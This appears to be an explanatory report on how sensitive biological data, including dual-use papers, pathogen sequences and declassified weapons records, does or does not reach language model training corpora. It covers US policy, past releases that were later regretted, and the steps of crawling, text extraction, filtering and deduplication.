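# Whether publicly released sensitive biological data ends up in language model training corpora

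## What is sensitive biological data, and what would it mean for a language model to absorb it?

Sensitive biological data is biological text, sequences or measurements whose wide availability could help someone cause serious harm. Governments, laboratories and journals have published some of it in articles, databases and declassified files. Companies train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on very large collections of public text. These collections may include some of the published documents and not others, and finding out whether a model has absorbed a particular document takes several steps.

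### Language models and biological models

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Its predictions depend on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. In training, a program gives the model a passage, compares its prediction with the words that actually come next, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the model would predict that passage better. After training on trillions of words, the model can summarise an article, write computer code or answer a question about cell biology. The text it trains on is called the training corpus. Most of the corpus is used in pretraining, the first and largest stage. Developers then use smaller, more selective sets of examples to teach the model to answer helpfully and to refuse some requests.

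Much of a typical training corpus comes from web crawls, which are automated copies of many web pages. Developers often start with Common Crawl, a public archive of such crawls. The corpus is too large for anyone to read in full before training. The trained model keeps only its weights, not the documents as separate files, so anything it outputs about a particular document without access to outside sources must come from those weights.

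Biological AI models work on similar principles to language models. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, use the term for models that train on, or can meaningfully manipulate, substantial quantities of biological data, such as genetic sequences, protein structures and images. One of the best known is Evo 2, which trained on roughly nine trillion base pairs (the "letters" of DNA), according to Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Evo 2 continues a stretch of genome much as a language model continues a sentence. It can estimate the effect of a mutation or propose a new sequence, but it can't answer questions in English about how to run an experiment. Evaluators can test a language model with written questions, but to test Evo 2 they had to adapt a set of computational tasks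 about proteins, as Pannu and colleagues describe.

The distinction between language models and biological models has become less sharp. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes general-purpose models that design proteins through reasoning and code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. The data also overlap. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the main scientific advisory body in the United States, lists general text and images from the internet among the data behind AI for biology. The distinction is still useful for asking what happens to a published document, because language models rely mainly on prose and biological models mainly on large sequence collections.

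### What makes biological data sensitive

Most worrying biological information is dual-use, meaning it is useful both for legitimate research and for causing harm. The glossary of WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) applies the term to knowledge, methods, products and technologies that come from peaceful research but could be used for harm. For example, a study of why one strain of a virus spreads faster than another can help vaccine planners, but it could also help someone who wants a strain to spread. Research is only labelled dual-use if someone notices this potential, and WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), a supplement to the framework, warns that many researchers may not fully recognise when their work has it.

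The other basic term is "information hazard", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises from the actual or potential spread of "(true) information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes false information, though that can also do harm. Three of the paper's subtypes apply to published biology. A data hazard comes from specific data, and Bostrom's example is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea alone, because a capable person can work out the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to facts that are already public.

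Attention hazards can arise even when information is already public. A person who wants to do harm faces a vast number of possible methods and does not know which are promising, so anyone who singles out a promising one shortens the search. A corpus of billions of documents does not single one out, but a model that answers a direct question might. Whether models give that kind of help has to be tested, because Bostrom's argument predates them and cannot establish it. The paper also deliberately leaves benefits aside, so calling a document an information hazard means that it could do harm, not that it should have stayed secret.

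WHO uses the word "hazard" a little differently, and more helpfully here. Its glossary defines a hazard as an object, situation or piece of information with the potential to cause harm, which becomes a risk only when one considers how likely and how bad the harm would be. By that definition, a laboratory report can be a hazard whether it is in a filing cabinet or a training corpus. The risk depends on what a model learned from the report, who asks about it, and what else that person would need to cause harm.

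The term "information hazard" now appears in government policy. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) replaced its earlier rules on dual-use research with a policy that bars federal funding for experiments that make biological agents more dangerous. The policy lists "an information hazard" among the "significant negative societal consequences" that bring an experiment under it, but does not define the phrase. It also leaves purely computational research largely outside the prohibition. Because the policy governs which experiments can receive public money, it gives little guidance on which existing documents count as sensitive.

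### The main kinds

The most familiar kind of sensitive biological data is written methods and findings, which appear in journal articles, theses, laboratory protocols and patents. Nearly all of this literature is harmless, but a small part describes a technique or reports a result that someone could misuse. A language model can absorb this kind of data most directly because it is ordinary prose.

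Pathogen sequences record the order of the units in the genome or proteins of a virus or bacterium. Evidence that these sequences matter for AI comes from models trained without some of them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, did noticeably worse on virus-related tests when its developers withheld viral proteins from training. The developers of Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus), and the model was poor at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans. But both are biological AI models. Training a language model on a web page that contains a few lines of genome is very different, so these results are weak evidence about chatbots.

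Functional data consists of measurements that link a pathogen's genetic sequence to what it does, such as how well it spreads. This is hard to infer from a genome alone because cells and organisms are complicated and noisy. Pannu and colleagues describe functional data as a current barrier to more capable biological models. Bloomfield and colleagues rank it above bare sequences in their proposed five-tier scale of Biosecurity Data Levels for pathogen data. They acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the ranking would need revision if that approach generalises.

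The National Academies are more sceptical that anyone can draw such fine lines. It is hard to determine which features of the training data lead a neural network to a given prediction. Nobody can therefore pick out in advance the few data points whose removal would stop a model from predicting, for example, that a virus will become more virulent, while leaving it able to predict that a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. On this view, developers can instead leave out large swaths of data, but they lose the benefits too. Bloomfield and colleagues would answer that they are concerned with a narrow subset of newly created data, and that the vast majority of biological data should stay unrestricted. Who is right depends on how closely a model's abilities follow the type of data it trained on, which needs to be tested by experiment, and few such experiments have been done so far.

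Several governments, including those of the United States and the Soviet Union, ran biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century. Some of their records have since become public through declassification, a government's decision that a secret record no longer needs protection. These records fit WHO's definition of dual-use awkwardly because the work in them was never peaceful, although historians, arms-control specialists and defensive researchers have legitimate reasons to read them. They also offer the clearest example of the compilation effect (or mosaic effect), in which items that are harmless individually become sensitive when combined. An official may correctly judge a single page to be harmless without knowing what it adds to a thousand others. The records are mostly prose, so like articles and protocols, they could become training text for a language model.

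Human genomic data, the DNA sequences of patients and research volunteers, is sensitive for another reason. It mainly endangers the people in the dataset, because an outsider might identify them and learn about their health or family relationships. The National Academies observe that the genomic data-sharing policies the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued in 2007 and 2014 deal mainly with human privacy, not with hazards from bacterial or viral data. To protect privacy, NIH requires researchers to apply for access to dbGaP, its database of human genetic and health data. All of Us, a large NIH research programme, lets approved users analyse records inside a secure system but does not let them remove individual-level data or train outside AI models on the data. These arrangements are useful precedents for guarding pathogen data, but human genomic data is peripheral to this report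 because it reveals far more about its donors than about how to cause an outbreak.

### From public to learned

A language model usually absorbs a document's content in four steps, and the process can stop after any of the first three. First, the document becomes public. Second, a crawler copies it. Third, the copy ends up in a training corpus, after developers have discarded much of what the crawler collected. Fourth, the model learns the content, meaning it can use that content in an answer without being given the document.

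Data can be public without ever being copied by a web crawler. In an invented example, a small botanical garden runs a trial in 1974 and finds that a tulip variety called Harbour Lantern flowers eleven days early after its bulbs spend the winter in the chapel cellar. A gardener types a report and files it. Fifty years later the garden opens its archive, and any visitor to the reading room can ask for the report. The report is now public, but no crawler has copied it because it isn't online. A crawler would also miss it if the garden had put it online behind a search form that the crawler couldn't fill in.

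Next the garden posts a scan on its website, and a crawler collects it. The scan is a picture of faded typescript. When a developer's software tries to turn the picture into text, the result is half gibberish, and an automatic quality check throws it out. The report has been through a crawl and is in no corpus. (The selection that corpus builders carry out is a subject in itself, and poor scans are only one of many things they discard.)

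Suppose a volunteer types out a clean copy of the report, and this one stays in the corpus. It is four pages among billions, and it gives the figure of eleven days once. Training on those pages changes the model's weights very slightly, and training on the rest of the corpus changes them again. The finished model has not learned the report's contents, even though the report is in the corpus, so when a user asks how early Harbour Lantern flowered, it guesses a fortnight.

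If a hundred gardening columnists had repeated the figure, however, the model might learn it from their columns and answer "eleven days" even if the report itself had never entered the corpus. A correct answer therefore does not prove that a given document was in the training data, and keeping one document out does not guarantee that a model will lack its content. A refusal also does not prove that the model lacks the information, since developers train models to decline some questions that they could answer.

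A model can also use a document that was not in its training data. In retrieval, software fetches the document while the model is answering, for example through a web search, and gives the model the text along with the user's question. If the garden posts its clean copy a week after training ends, a chatbot with web search can find the page and give the right figure. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so in a new conversation without search the same model will go back to guessing a fortnight. If the garden takes the page down and no copies remain elsewhere, chatbots can no longer retrieve it, but a model that learned the figure in training would still have it. If a developer instead removes the report from the training corpus, that does not stop a chatbot from looking it up.

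## Why is such data made public, and what has happened when a release was regretted?

Most biological data on the public web is there because someone had a duty, or at least a good reason, to publish it. Funders expect scientists to share what public money has paid for, and laws entitle citizens to see much of what their governments hold. Nearly all of these rules were written before ChatGPT, by people who were not thinking about training corpora.

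### Rules and habits that favour release

In 2003, NIH, the main American funder of medical research, began asking for data-sharing plans from researchers seeking more than $500,000 in direct costs. In 2007 it removed that threshold for studies that scan many people's genomes for links to disease. The National Academies attribute the change largely to fraudulent papers in prominent journals whose results other scientists could not reproduce. Shared data lets outsiders check such results. The 2003 policy allowed exemptions for biosafety or national security, but researchers had to notice the problem and ask for one.

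Journal articles have also become more openly available. In 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) told federal agencies to make the articles they fund free to read as soon as they are published. Until then, publishers could insist on a delay of up to a year. NIH's version of the rule took effect in July 2025.

The OPEN Government Data Act, which became law in January 2019, covers data that agencies hold themselves. It makes openness the default and requires machine-readable formats. The act also directs the White House budget office to consider the compilation effect when advising agencies. However, an agency can only weigh the combinations it knows about, and it cannot know what others will publish later.

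Older government records become public on request or with age. Under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966 (FOIA), anyone can request a record from a federal agency, which must release it unless an exemption applies, such as the one for properly classified information. Since 1996, agencies have also had to post online the released records that people are likely to request again. A document that one historian requests can therefore end up on a public website, where a crawler may find it.

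Classification can also expire, and a 2009 executive order automatically declassifies most records of lasting historical value after 25 years. Agencies can hold back information that would help someone develop or use weapons of mass destruction, but after 50 years the standing exception covers only the "key design concepts" of such weapons. The American offensive biological weapons programme ended in 1969, so its newest records reached that age in 2019. A declassified record may still not be online, though. Like the garden's tulip report, it can stay in a box until somebody asks for it or scans it.

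Biologists also publish early by choice. Many post preprints, which are manuscripts that have not yet been peer reviewed. The largest biology preprint server, bioRxiv, screens submissions for material that might pose a biosecurity risk, but the check is quick, taking days, while a journal's review can take months. The case for speed is very strong in an outbreak. Chinese scientists released the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, which let vaccine designers start from the sequence without waiting for a sample. The first volunteer received an experimental vaccine about nine weeks later.

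Open data has also made some of the best-known work in AI possible. The National Academies cite models that predict how proteins fold, which were trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures. Nobody could have listed all its uses when scientists began filling it, and a rule requiring a known use before each release would have prevented valuable research.

However, some of the benefits of sharing data remain when access is restricted. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, credits UK Biobank, which links genetic and health records from 500,000 people, with more than 18,000 scientific papers. Researchers get those records under a single set of access rules and can't download them from a web page. During the pandemic, much of the world's sharing of virus sequences went through GISAID, a database whose users must register and accept terms. Deciding whether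 to restrict access is harder when the value of the data depends on strangers being able to find it.

### What the existing controls cover

American law controls physical samples of dangerous pathogens more tightly than information about them. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates a list of microbes and toxins that could severely threaten health or agriculture. A 1996 law covered only the transfer of these agents. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, Congress extended the rules to possession after someone mailed anthrax in the autumn of 2001, and laboratories had until September 2002 to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

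These rules do not restrict who may read a select agent's genome, and Judd points out that many of the sequences remain in public databases. The rules do cover physical DNA and RNA that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, so a laboratory would need approval to possess that material but not to download its sequence.

This gap mattered less when a sequence was of little use without the organism. That was already changing in July 2002, a month after President Bush signed the possession law, when scientists in New York reported that they had built infectious poliovirus from its published sequence. Governments have since tried to control who can turn a sequence into DNA by having suppliers check their orders. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the latest American screening policy covers only federally funded science.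 In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined scientists in asking for a law to make screening mandatory, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

Screening DNA orders makes a stolen or downloaded sequence harder to use, but it doesn't restrict prose, which is mainly what language models learn from. Written methods are less protected than pathogens. American export controls can restrict sending unpublished technical information abroad, but they generally stop applying once the information is published. Whether to publish an unclassified paper is therefore mostly up to its authors and editors, subject to any conditions set by the funder.

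### Oversight of dual-use research in the United States

Those conditions have been unsettled since May 2025. The government had issued oversight policies in 2012, 2014 and 2017 for different kinds of risky research, and a 2024 policy was meant to bring them together. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had prepared for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order that gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might make a pathogen more dangerous, which officials call "dangerous gain-of-function" research.

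The deadline passed in early September without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist at Rutgers University who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

Under the new policy, researchers who apply for federal money must state in writing whether their work could count as dangerous gain-of-function research. An independent board reviews the borderline proposals and may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers answered no. An institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years for violations. The policy mostly excludes privately funded work, although the government has asked a working group to examine such work. OSTP must convene a group of agencies to monitor developments involving both AI and biology.

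The policy is much less strict about publication than about funding. Researchers must describe their precautions to a journal only if the journal asks. It says editors "could consider" stricter review for risky manuscripts. Institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security, but the policy gives no procedure for identifying such information. A project's plan for limiting risks can include warning a publisher before submission. This is probably the strongest publication measure because it involves an editor while the paper can still be changed, but it applies only to projects that someone has already flagged as dangerous.

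Scientists' reactions have been mixed. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that some, including some supporters of tighter rules, worry the vague wording will make it less clear which studies the government will fund. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad categories would hinder outbreak response, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. If the critics are right about the wording, cautious researchers may drop useful work, and others may decide the definition doesn't apply to them.

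The new system is not yet complete. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave agencies 120 days to publish their guidance, a period that ended in November. It keeps flagged projects on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. Research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up the committees that will review proposals.

### Weapons reports withdrawn in 2002

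Governments have sometimes tried to withdraw information after releasing it. In January 2002, a few months after anthrax letters killed five people, the New York Times reported that the public could obtain declassified American reports on making biological weapons. Federal agencies routinely sold such reports to historians and researchers, and released more sensitive papers in response to Freedom of Information Act requests, according to HeraldNet's *Germ documents debated*, an Associated Press story from the time.

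Harry Dangerfield, a retired Army colonel, was preparing a report urging the military to reclassify more than 200 of the documents, which he regarded as cookbooks. The Independent reported that other scientists and military experts lobbied the White House to restore secrecy to hundreds or even thousands of papers. John Marburger, who directed OSTP, was less sure. He observed that the reports reflected biology as it was understood almost fifty years earlier and that their usefulness was unclear.

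Some well-informed scientists also wanted a narrower response. Ronald Atlas, president-elect of the American Society for Microbiology, opposed releasing "how-to manuals" but favoured releasing dual-use information that could protect public health. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2002) also quoted a critic who thought people with detailed hands-on knowledge might make the best judges, even if they had never worked in a secret programme. This is sensible, because an official without practical experience can recognise an alarming title but can't tell whether a method would work or whether a missing step makes it useless.

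In February the Bush administration withdrew more than 6,600 technical reports on biological and chemical weapons so that officials could review them, according to Secrecy News (2002), the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists. This was about thirty times the number that Dangerfield wanted to reclassify. The administration also asked scientific societies to limit what they published.

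The withdrawal probably slowed newcomers down, but it did not make the reports secret again. Steven Garfinkel, who had run the federal office that oversees classification, said people could still request them under FOIA, though they would face delays. His comments appear in Neowin's *W.House Withdraws Documents on Germ Warfare*, a summary of New York Times reporting. Officials also could not recall the copies that agencies had already sold. A buyer with a paper report would have had to scan it before it could spread online, but scanning has become much easier since 2002.

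### The Iraqi document portal of 2006

In March 2006 the office of the US Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies, began posting a large archive of documents that American forces had captured in Iraq, before anyone in government had read all of it. Government translators had a huge backlog, and Republican members of Congress had pressed for the release in the hope that volunteers who read Arabic would find evidence about Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes.

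That spring, United Nations arms inspectors objected to a document about chemical weapons, and officials took it down but left the rest of the site up. By the autumn, the site included accounts of Iraq's nuclear research from before the 1991 Gulf War. Officials at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, privately protested that some of the detail could help a country build a bomb. The government closed the whole site in November, after the New York Times asked about the documents.

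FAS's *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* disputed how much harm the release could have done. It conceded that some nuclear weapons secrets remain, but said that the basics of building such weapons had long been public and that North Korea and Iran had not needed Iraqi papers to pursue their programmes. This argument is good for governments with large budgets but weaker for a small group, which might save months by reading a clear account of what another team tried.

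FAS also complained that the Times reporter, William Broad, had a taste for sensational stories about badly kept secrets, and had written the front-page article on the germ-weapons reports in 2002. Both stories created the attention hazard that Bostrom describes, because a very large audience learned from them that particular documents were worth having. But they also prompted officials to act. Telling the government privately is a better option for someone who finds a dangerous file on a government website, but the agency's private protest had not closed the site before the newspaper called.

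Closing the portal ended easy official access to the data, but it could not delete any copies visitors had saved during the previous seven months or so. Common Crawl's archive begins in 2008, so it cannot have copied the site directly. However, someone who had downloaded the files could have posted them elsewhere later, where a crawler might collect them.

### The H5N1 papers of 2011–12

The dispute over H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it infects, began before the research was published. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan had separately produced viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research. NIH had helped fund both teams. Fouchier's team submitted its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*.

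In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the American government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. The board worried that someone could misuse the methods and that a release could not be undone. Many flu researchers answered that health officials needed to know which changes to watch for in wild viruses, and that other laboratories needed to check the work. In January 2012 leading flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, agreed to pause this kind of research for sixty days, but the pause lasted a year.

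If the journals cut details from the papers, somebody would have to decide which scientists could still see them, and no organisation had a system for doing that. Participants at a WHO meeting in February 2012 concluded that such a system could not be set up quickly and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the advisory board looked at revised manuscripts and changed its recommendation. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper, and supported publishing Fouchier's by twelve votes to six. The board judged that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse and that the data might improve surveillance.

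The Dutch government had meanwhile insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending the final manuscript abroad. He applied under protest and received it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Both papers included their methods.

The papers were eventually published in full, and nothing was withdrawn. The case is still the most instructive of the three for anyone designing controls. Reviewers saw the papers while few copies existed, and the Dutch licence shows that a government could have stopped at least one of them, though only after a serious fight over scientific freedom. They had no option between full publication and secrecy, which later proposals for tiered access are meant to provide. The dispute also led the American government to issue its first formal policy on dual-use research in March 2012, the first in the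 series of rules that the 2026 policy replaced.

### Making government data ready for AI

Agencies now have a further reason to organise and share their data. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the world's largest and best "AI-ready" scientific datasets, meaning data that a program can use without much more cleaning. It also proposed a portal for secure access to restricted federal data, according to Axios (2025). In November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to train scientific AI models on federal data. The White House leads it, and the Department of Energy runs its shared computing platform. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the programme has since grown to include more than fifteen agencies, several of which will combine their biological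 datasets with AI models and automated laboratories to predict how living systems behave.

The White House's founding order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), requires the department to run the shared computing platform to federal cybersecurity standards, and access to data must respect classification, privacy and intellectual property. The department must vet users, and outside partners must follow "uniform and stringent" rules on data access, including compliance with export controls. The order does not mention pathogen data or biosecurity. An unclassified set of virus measurements with no patient data and no export restriction could meet all these conditions and still be the kind of functional data that worries Bloomfield and colleagues.

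Much depends on how the department turns those terms into working rules. In March 2026 an expert group was still devising the plan for cybersecurity and user vetting, according to a presentation by the Department of Energy (2026). In an April fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Data Team*, the department promises detailed access controls and records of where data came from and how people use it. GovCIO reported that the first funding round opened the platform to 342 organisations, including universities and companies.

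NIH has its own branch of the programme, with more than $1.2 billion in current and planned funding aligned with its goals. In the *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* (2026), NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, promises data security "from the outset" and refers to the sensitivity of patient data. NIH's earlier sharing policies also emphasised privacy, but removing patients' names does not make a dataset about a virus safer.

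Combining datasets also creates risks. NIH's data is scattered across 27 institutes and centres, and one of its officials, Chris Kinsinger, told a conference in September 2026 that progress would depend less on AI than on researchers being able to find and use good data, according to MeriTalk. Judd agrees that the fragmentation holds science back, but warns that a combined collection gives an attacker a single target. It could also let someone reconstruct a pathogen's characteristics from records that reveal little separately. Judd presents this as a risk to plan for and cites no case in which it has happened. Such reconstruction would be the compilation effect on a much larger scale than a declassification officer would have faced, which is a reason to assess the combined collection as well as its parts.

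The Department of Energy's Genesis plans also include turning historical nuclear records, many of which exist only as notes, printed pages or photographs, into searchable datasets, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026). The plan calls for a secure central archive with access controls throughout. The same technique would work on biological records, and would let software read scans as poor as the one that kept the tulip report out of a corpus. If an agency ever did this for a declassified weapons archive without the access controls, it would repeat the 2006 release with text that is far easier to search.

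A web crawler cannot collect data from inside a secure platform, so data from Genesis is more likely to enter a language model's training corpus through publication. Under Department of Energy guidance, teams should publish their data in suitable community repositories when a project ends and keep unpublished working material under appropriate access controls. Some of those repositories are open to anyone, including web crawler operators. Researchers in the debate over pathogen data are, however, more concerned about specialised biological models than about ordinary chatbots, as Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University explained in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*.

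## How does a public document get into a training corpus?

A published document can enter a training corpus when a general web crawler copies it, or when a developer downloads a whole collection that contains it. Most leading companies do not disclose their training data, as *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) notes, so outsiders can't follow this process there. The best evidence comes from developers who publish their data. *Olmo 3* (2025), one of the most detailed accounts, lists what the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, kept and discarded while building the corpus for its Olmo 3 model. Commercial developers make their own choices, but many also start from Common Crawl.

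### What the crawler copies

Common Crawl releases a new archive about once a month, each with two to three billion web addresses, which is only a sample of the web. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), who work for the foundation behind Common Crawl, describe how the operators choose this sample. The operators limit how many pages the crawler takes from each site and rank sites by how closely links connect them to the rest of the web. The researchers model the result as a stable core that the crawler copies every time and a shifting outer shell that it copies only in part.

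In the simplest version of this model, each crawl copies a random fraction *c* of the shell. A page that stays online through *n* crawls then has a 1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ chance of being copied at least once. With invented figures of 20% and twelve crawls, that is about 93%. But when Paris and colleagues fitted the model to Common Crawl's records, they found signs that some pages are easier to reach than others. A page that the crawler missed last month is therefore more likely than average to be missed again, and no later step can recover a page that was never fetched.

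Many sites link to government agencies, which helps crawlers find their reports, but a report may sit several clicks down or behind a search form. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) reports that general crawls mostly collect a journal article's abstract page, not the PDF of the full paper. Publishers can also bar crawlers. The same paper cites a 2024 estimate that terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4, a widely used corpus that Google made from Common Crawl. Databases are usually the least likely of the three to be collected, because their records often appear only in response to a query and the full set is typically a compressed download.

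Long reports face another obstacle, because Common Crawl stores only the beginning of a very large file. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (Foppiano, 2026) measured the effect on 7.9 million PDFs from a 2021 crawl for which complete originals exist. The limit at the time, about one megabyte, truncated 23% of the files, which held 63% of the text. Two common programs recovered only 11.4% and 1.4% of the text in the truncated files, and the more successful one often opened a file and reported a page count but returned no words.

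Common Crawl raised its file size limit to about five megabytes in March 2025. The new limit would still cut off 6% of the same files, which contain 30% of the text. Scanned reports are especially likely to be cut off because every page is an image, and images take up much of a PDF's size.

A developer can go back to the original website for the complete file. *FinePDFs* (2025) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, did this for its own PDF corpus. The company's engineers tried to fetch 303 million files again and retrieved 162 million. They had less success with files from older crawls because many of the links no longer worked. If an agency had taken down a long report in the meantime, the engineers would have had only an unreadable fragment, unless they found another copy.

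### Turning files into text

Software then has to extract plain text from each file. Ordinary web pages are fairly easy, because their code marks the headings and paragraphs. PDFs are harder, because they store instructions for drawing each letter at a certain spot on the page and often don't record which letters belong to a column, a table or a footnote. The simplest programs infer the structure from font sizes and spacing. More elaborate ones first use a small model to identify the blocks on the page.

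Tables cause the most trouble. Hugging Face found that its software frequently misaligned columns and lost headers. When its engineers trained small models on different versions of the text, the one without any tables scored best. They suspected that their tests gave tables too little weight, so they kept the tables and cleaned up the worst ones. Measurements are hard to interpret without their column headings, so a paper's discussion of its results is more likely to reach a corpus intact than the data in its tables.

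A scanned page is stored as a picture, so programs can't extract its text until optical character recognition (OCR) software converts it. *GovScape* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) describes a search engine for more than ten million PDFs from American government websites. The search engine left out every page that had no text embedded in the file, which excluded any scan that nobody had already converted.

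Older OCR software recognised letters one at a time and did badly on faded or crooked type. Newer systems use a model that transcribes the whole page, which has made many old records worth processing again. For example, the developers of a Slovene language model obtained scans of old newspapers, books and journals from the national library. Some came with text from an earlier conversion, but it was so poor that they redid it with modern tools, according to *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026). Langlais and colleagues trained a model to repair bad OCR text when the original scan is missing or too damaged to read again.

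OCR is also fast enough to use on a very large scale. Hugging Face reached about five pages a second on a single high-end processor, which could read a 100,000-page archive in under six hours at that speed. To limit the cost, the company trained a program to decide which PDFs needed OCR and sent the rest through cheaper software. The sorting was imperfect, so some scans that needed OCR will have gone through the cheaper software and come out nearly empty.

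Newer OCR systems make errors that are harder to notice, because they may replace a smudged word with a plausible one, whereas older software produced gibberish that a quality filter could catch. Hugging Face warns that the newer models can also invent names, tables or full pages. Langlais and colleagues' repair model sometimes rewrites badly damaged text instead of correcting it. A declassified report could therefore enter a corpus as fluent prose with some of its technical details wrong.

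### Filtering, duplicates and mixing

Developers discard most of what they collect. The Allen Institute gathered web pages from 104 Common Crawl archives and used its own crawler to collect academic PDFs. The table shows how many documents *Olmo 3* reports remained after each stage.

| Stage | Web pages | Academic PDFs |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | 252.6 billion | 238 million |
| After text extraction, language and basic quality checks | 38.8 billion | 160 million |
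| After removal of duplicates | 9.7 billion | 156 million |
| After removal of documents with private information | no separate step | 148 million |
| After limits on tables and numbers | no separate step | 108 million |
| In the main training mix | 3.15 billion | 83.8 million |

About 1% of the web captures reached the final mix, compared with 35% of the PDFs. The gap is partly due to the web total including pages that were captured repeatedly over the years. But it also shows that a document's chances of inclusion depend a lot on how it was collected.

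The basic checks for web pages are based on form and remove pages that are very short or very long, repeat themselves, contain too many symbols or have too few letters. A government report in ordinary prose should pass, but a database file of sequences or measurements probably won't. For PDFs, the institute dropped any document that was more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers, so a paper with a few tables would survive, but a long appendix of results, posted separately, might not. It also kept only English text, which would have excluded a Soviet record in Russian, although that record could have stayed in Hugging Face's PDF corpus, which covers more than a thousand languages.

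The privacy check applied only to PDFs. It removed those that linked personal details to a named individual, unless they were a type of document meant for the public, such as research papers. It could remove an internal laboratory record containing staff medical details even if a government had since declassified it.

Removing duplicates reduces the number of copies more than the range of content. Exact copies made up 67% of the remaining web pages, and the institute then looked for near-copies, such as the same article with a different header. From each group it kept the version with the latest crawl date. If ten websites host the same report, the corpus should end up with one copy. But two OCR versions of a bad scan may differ so much that both stay in the corpus.

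The institute then sorted the web pages by topic and used a program to score their quality. It had trained the program to recognise text that resembles good answers and simple explanations, including posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. A clear summary of a technical report may therefore score higher than the report. For example, the institute discarded the bottom 40% of pages on one topic and repeated the top 5% seven times.

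Mixing, the last step, sets how much each source and topic contributes. The institute trained many small models on different mixtures and chose proportions that it predicted would do well on its tests. These proportions gave much more weight to web pages about science, mathematics and technology. A well-written biology article could get more weight for both its topic and its score. Very small sources can be left out at this stage because the institute didn't think they could affect a model, and it held some of them back for a shorter, later round of training.

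None of these steps tests whether a document is dangerous, which is a job for separate safety filters.

### Collections that bypass the crawl

For biology, text taken directly from archives and research collections probably matters more than the general crawl. PubMed Central, the US government's free archive of biomedical papers, offers many of its articles for bulk download. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed text, includes papers from PubMed Central and from peS2o, a large collection of research articles. It also uses source files from the preprint server arXiv, which are already marked-up text and so don't require PDF extraction. The Pile, an influential corpus from 2020, contained PubMed Central articles and the background sections of US patents.

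Corpus builders have reason to include scientific papers because open-access rules, including the NIH policy that took effect in 2025, have made them easier to obtain, and because researchers consider scientific text important for a model's knowledge and reasoning. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) reports that the academic text in one planned open corpus came overwhelmingly from the physical and biological sciences, mathematics and law, because publishing customs in the humanities and social sciences make their research harder to gather.

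Corpora made entirely from PDFs are another direct route for full papers and long reports. PDFs are scarce on the web but long. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset from German academic websites, they account for 9% of the documents but 27% of the tokens (words and word fragments). Hugging Face's PDF corpus contains about three trillion tokens from 475 million PDFs. Released models have trained on parts of it, including EngGPT2, which used the Italian portion (*EngGPT2*, 2026). *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports that another model's developers collected tens of millions of PDFs because specialised subjects, including medicine, are underrepresented in ordinary web text.

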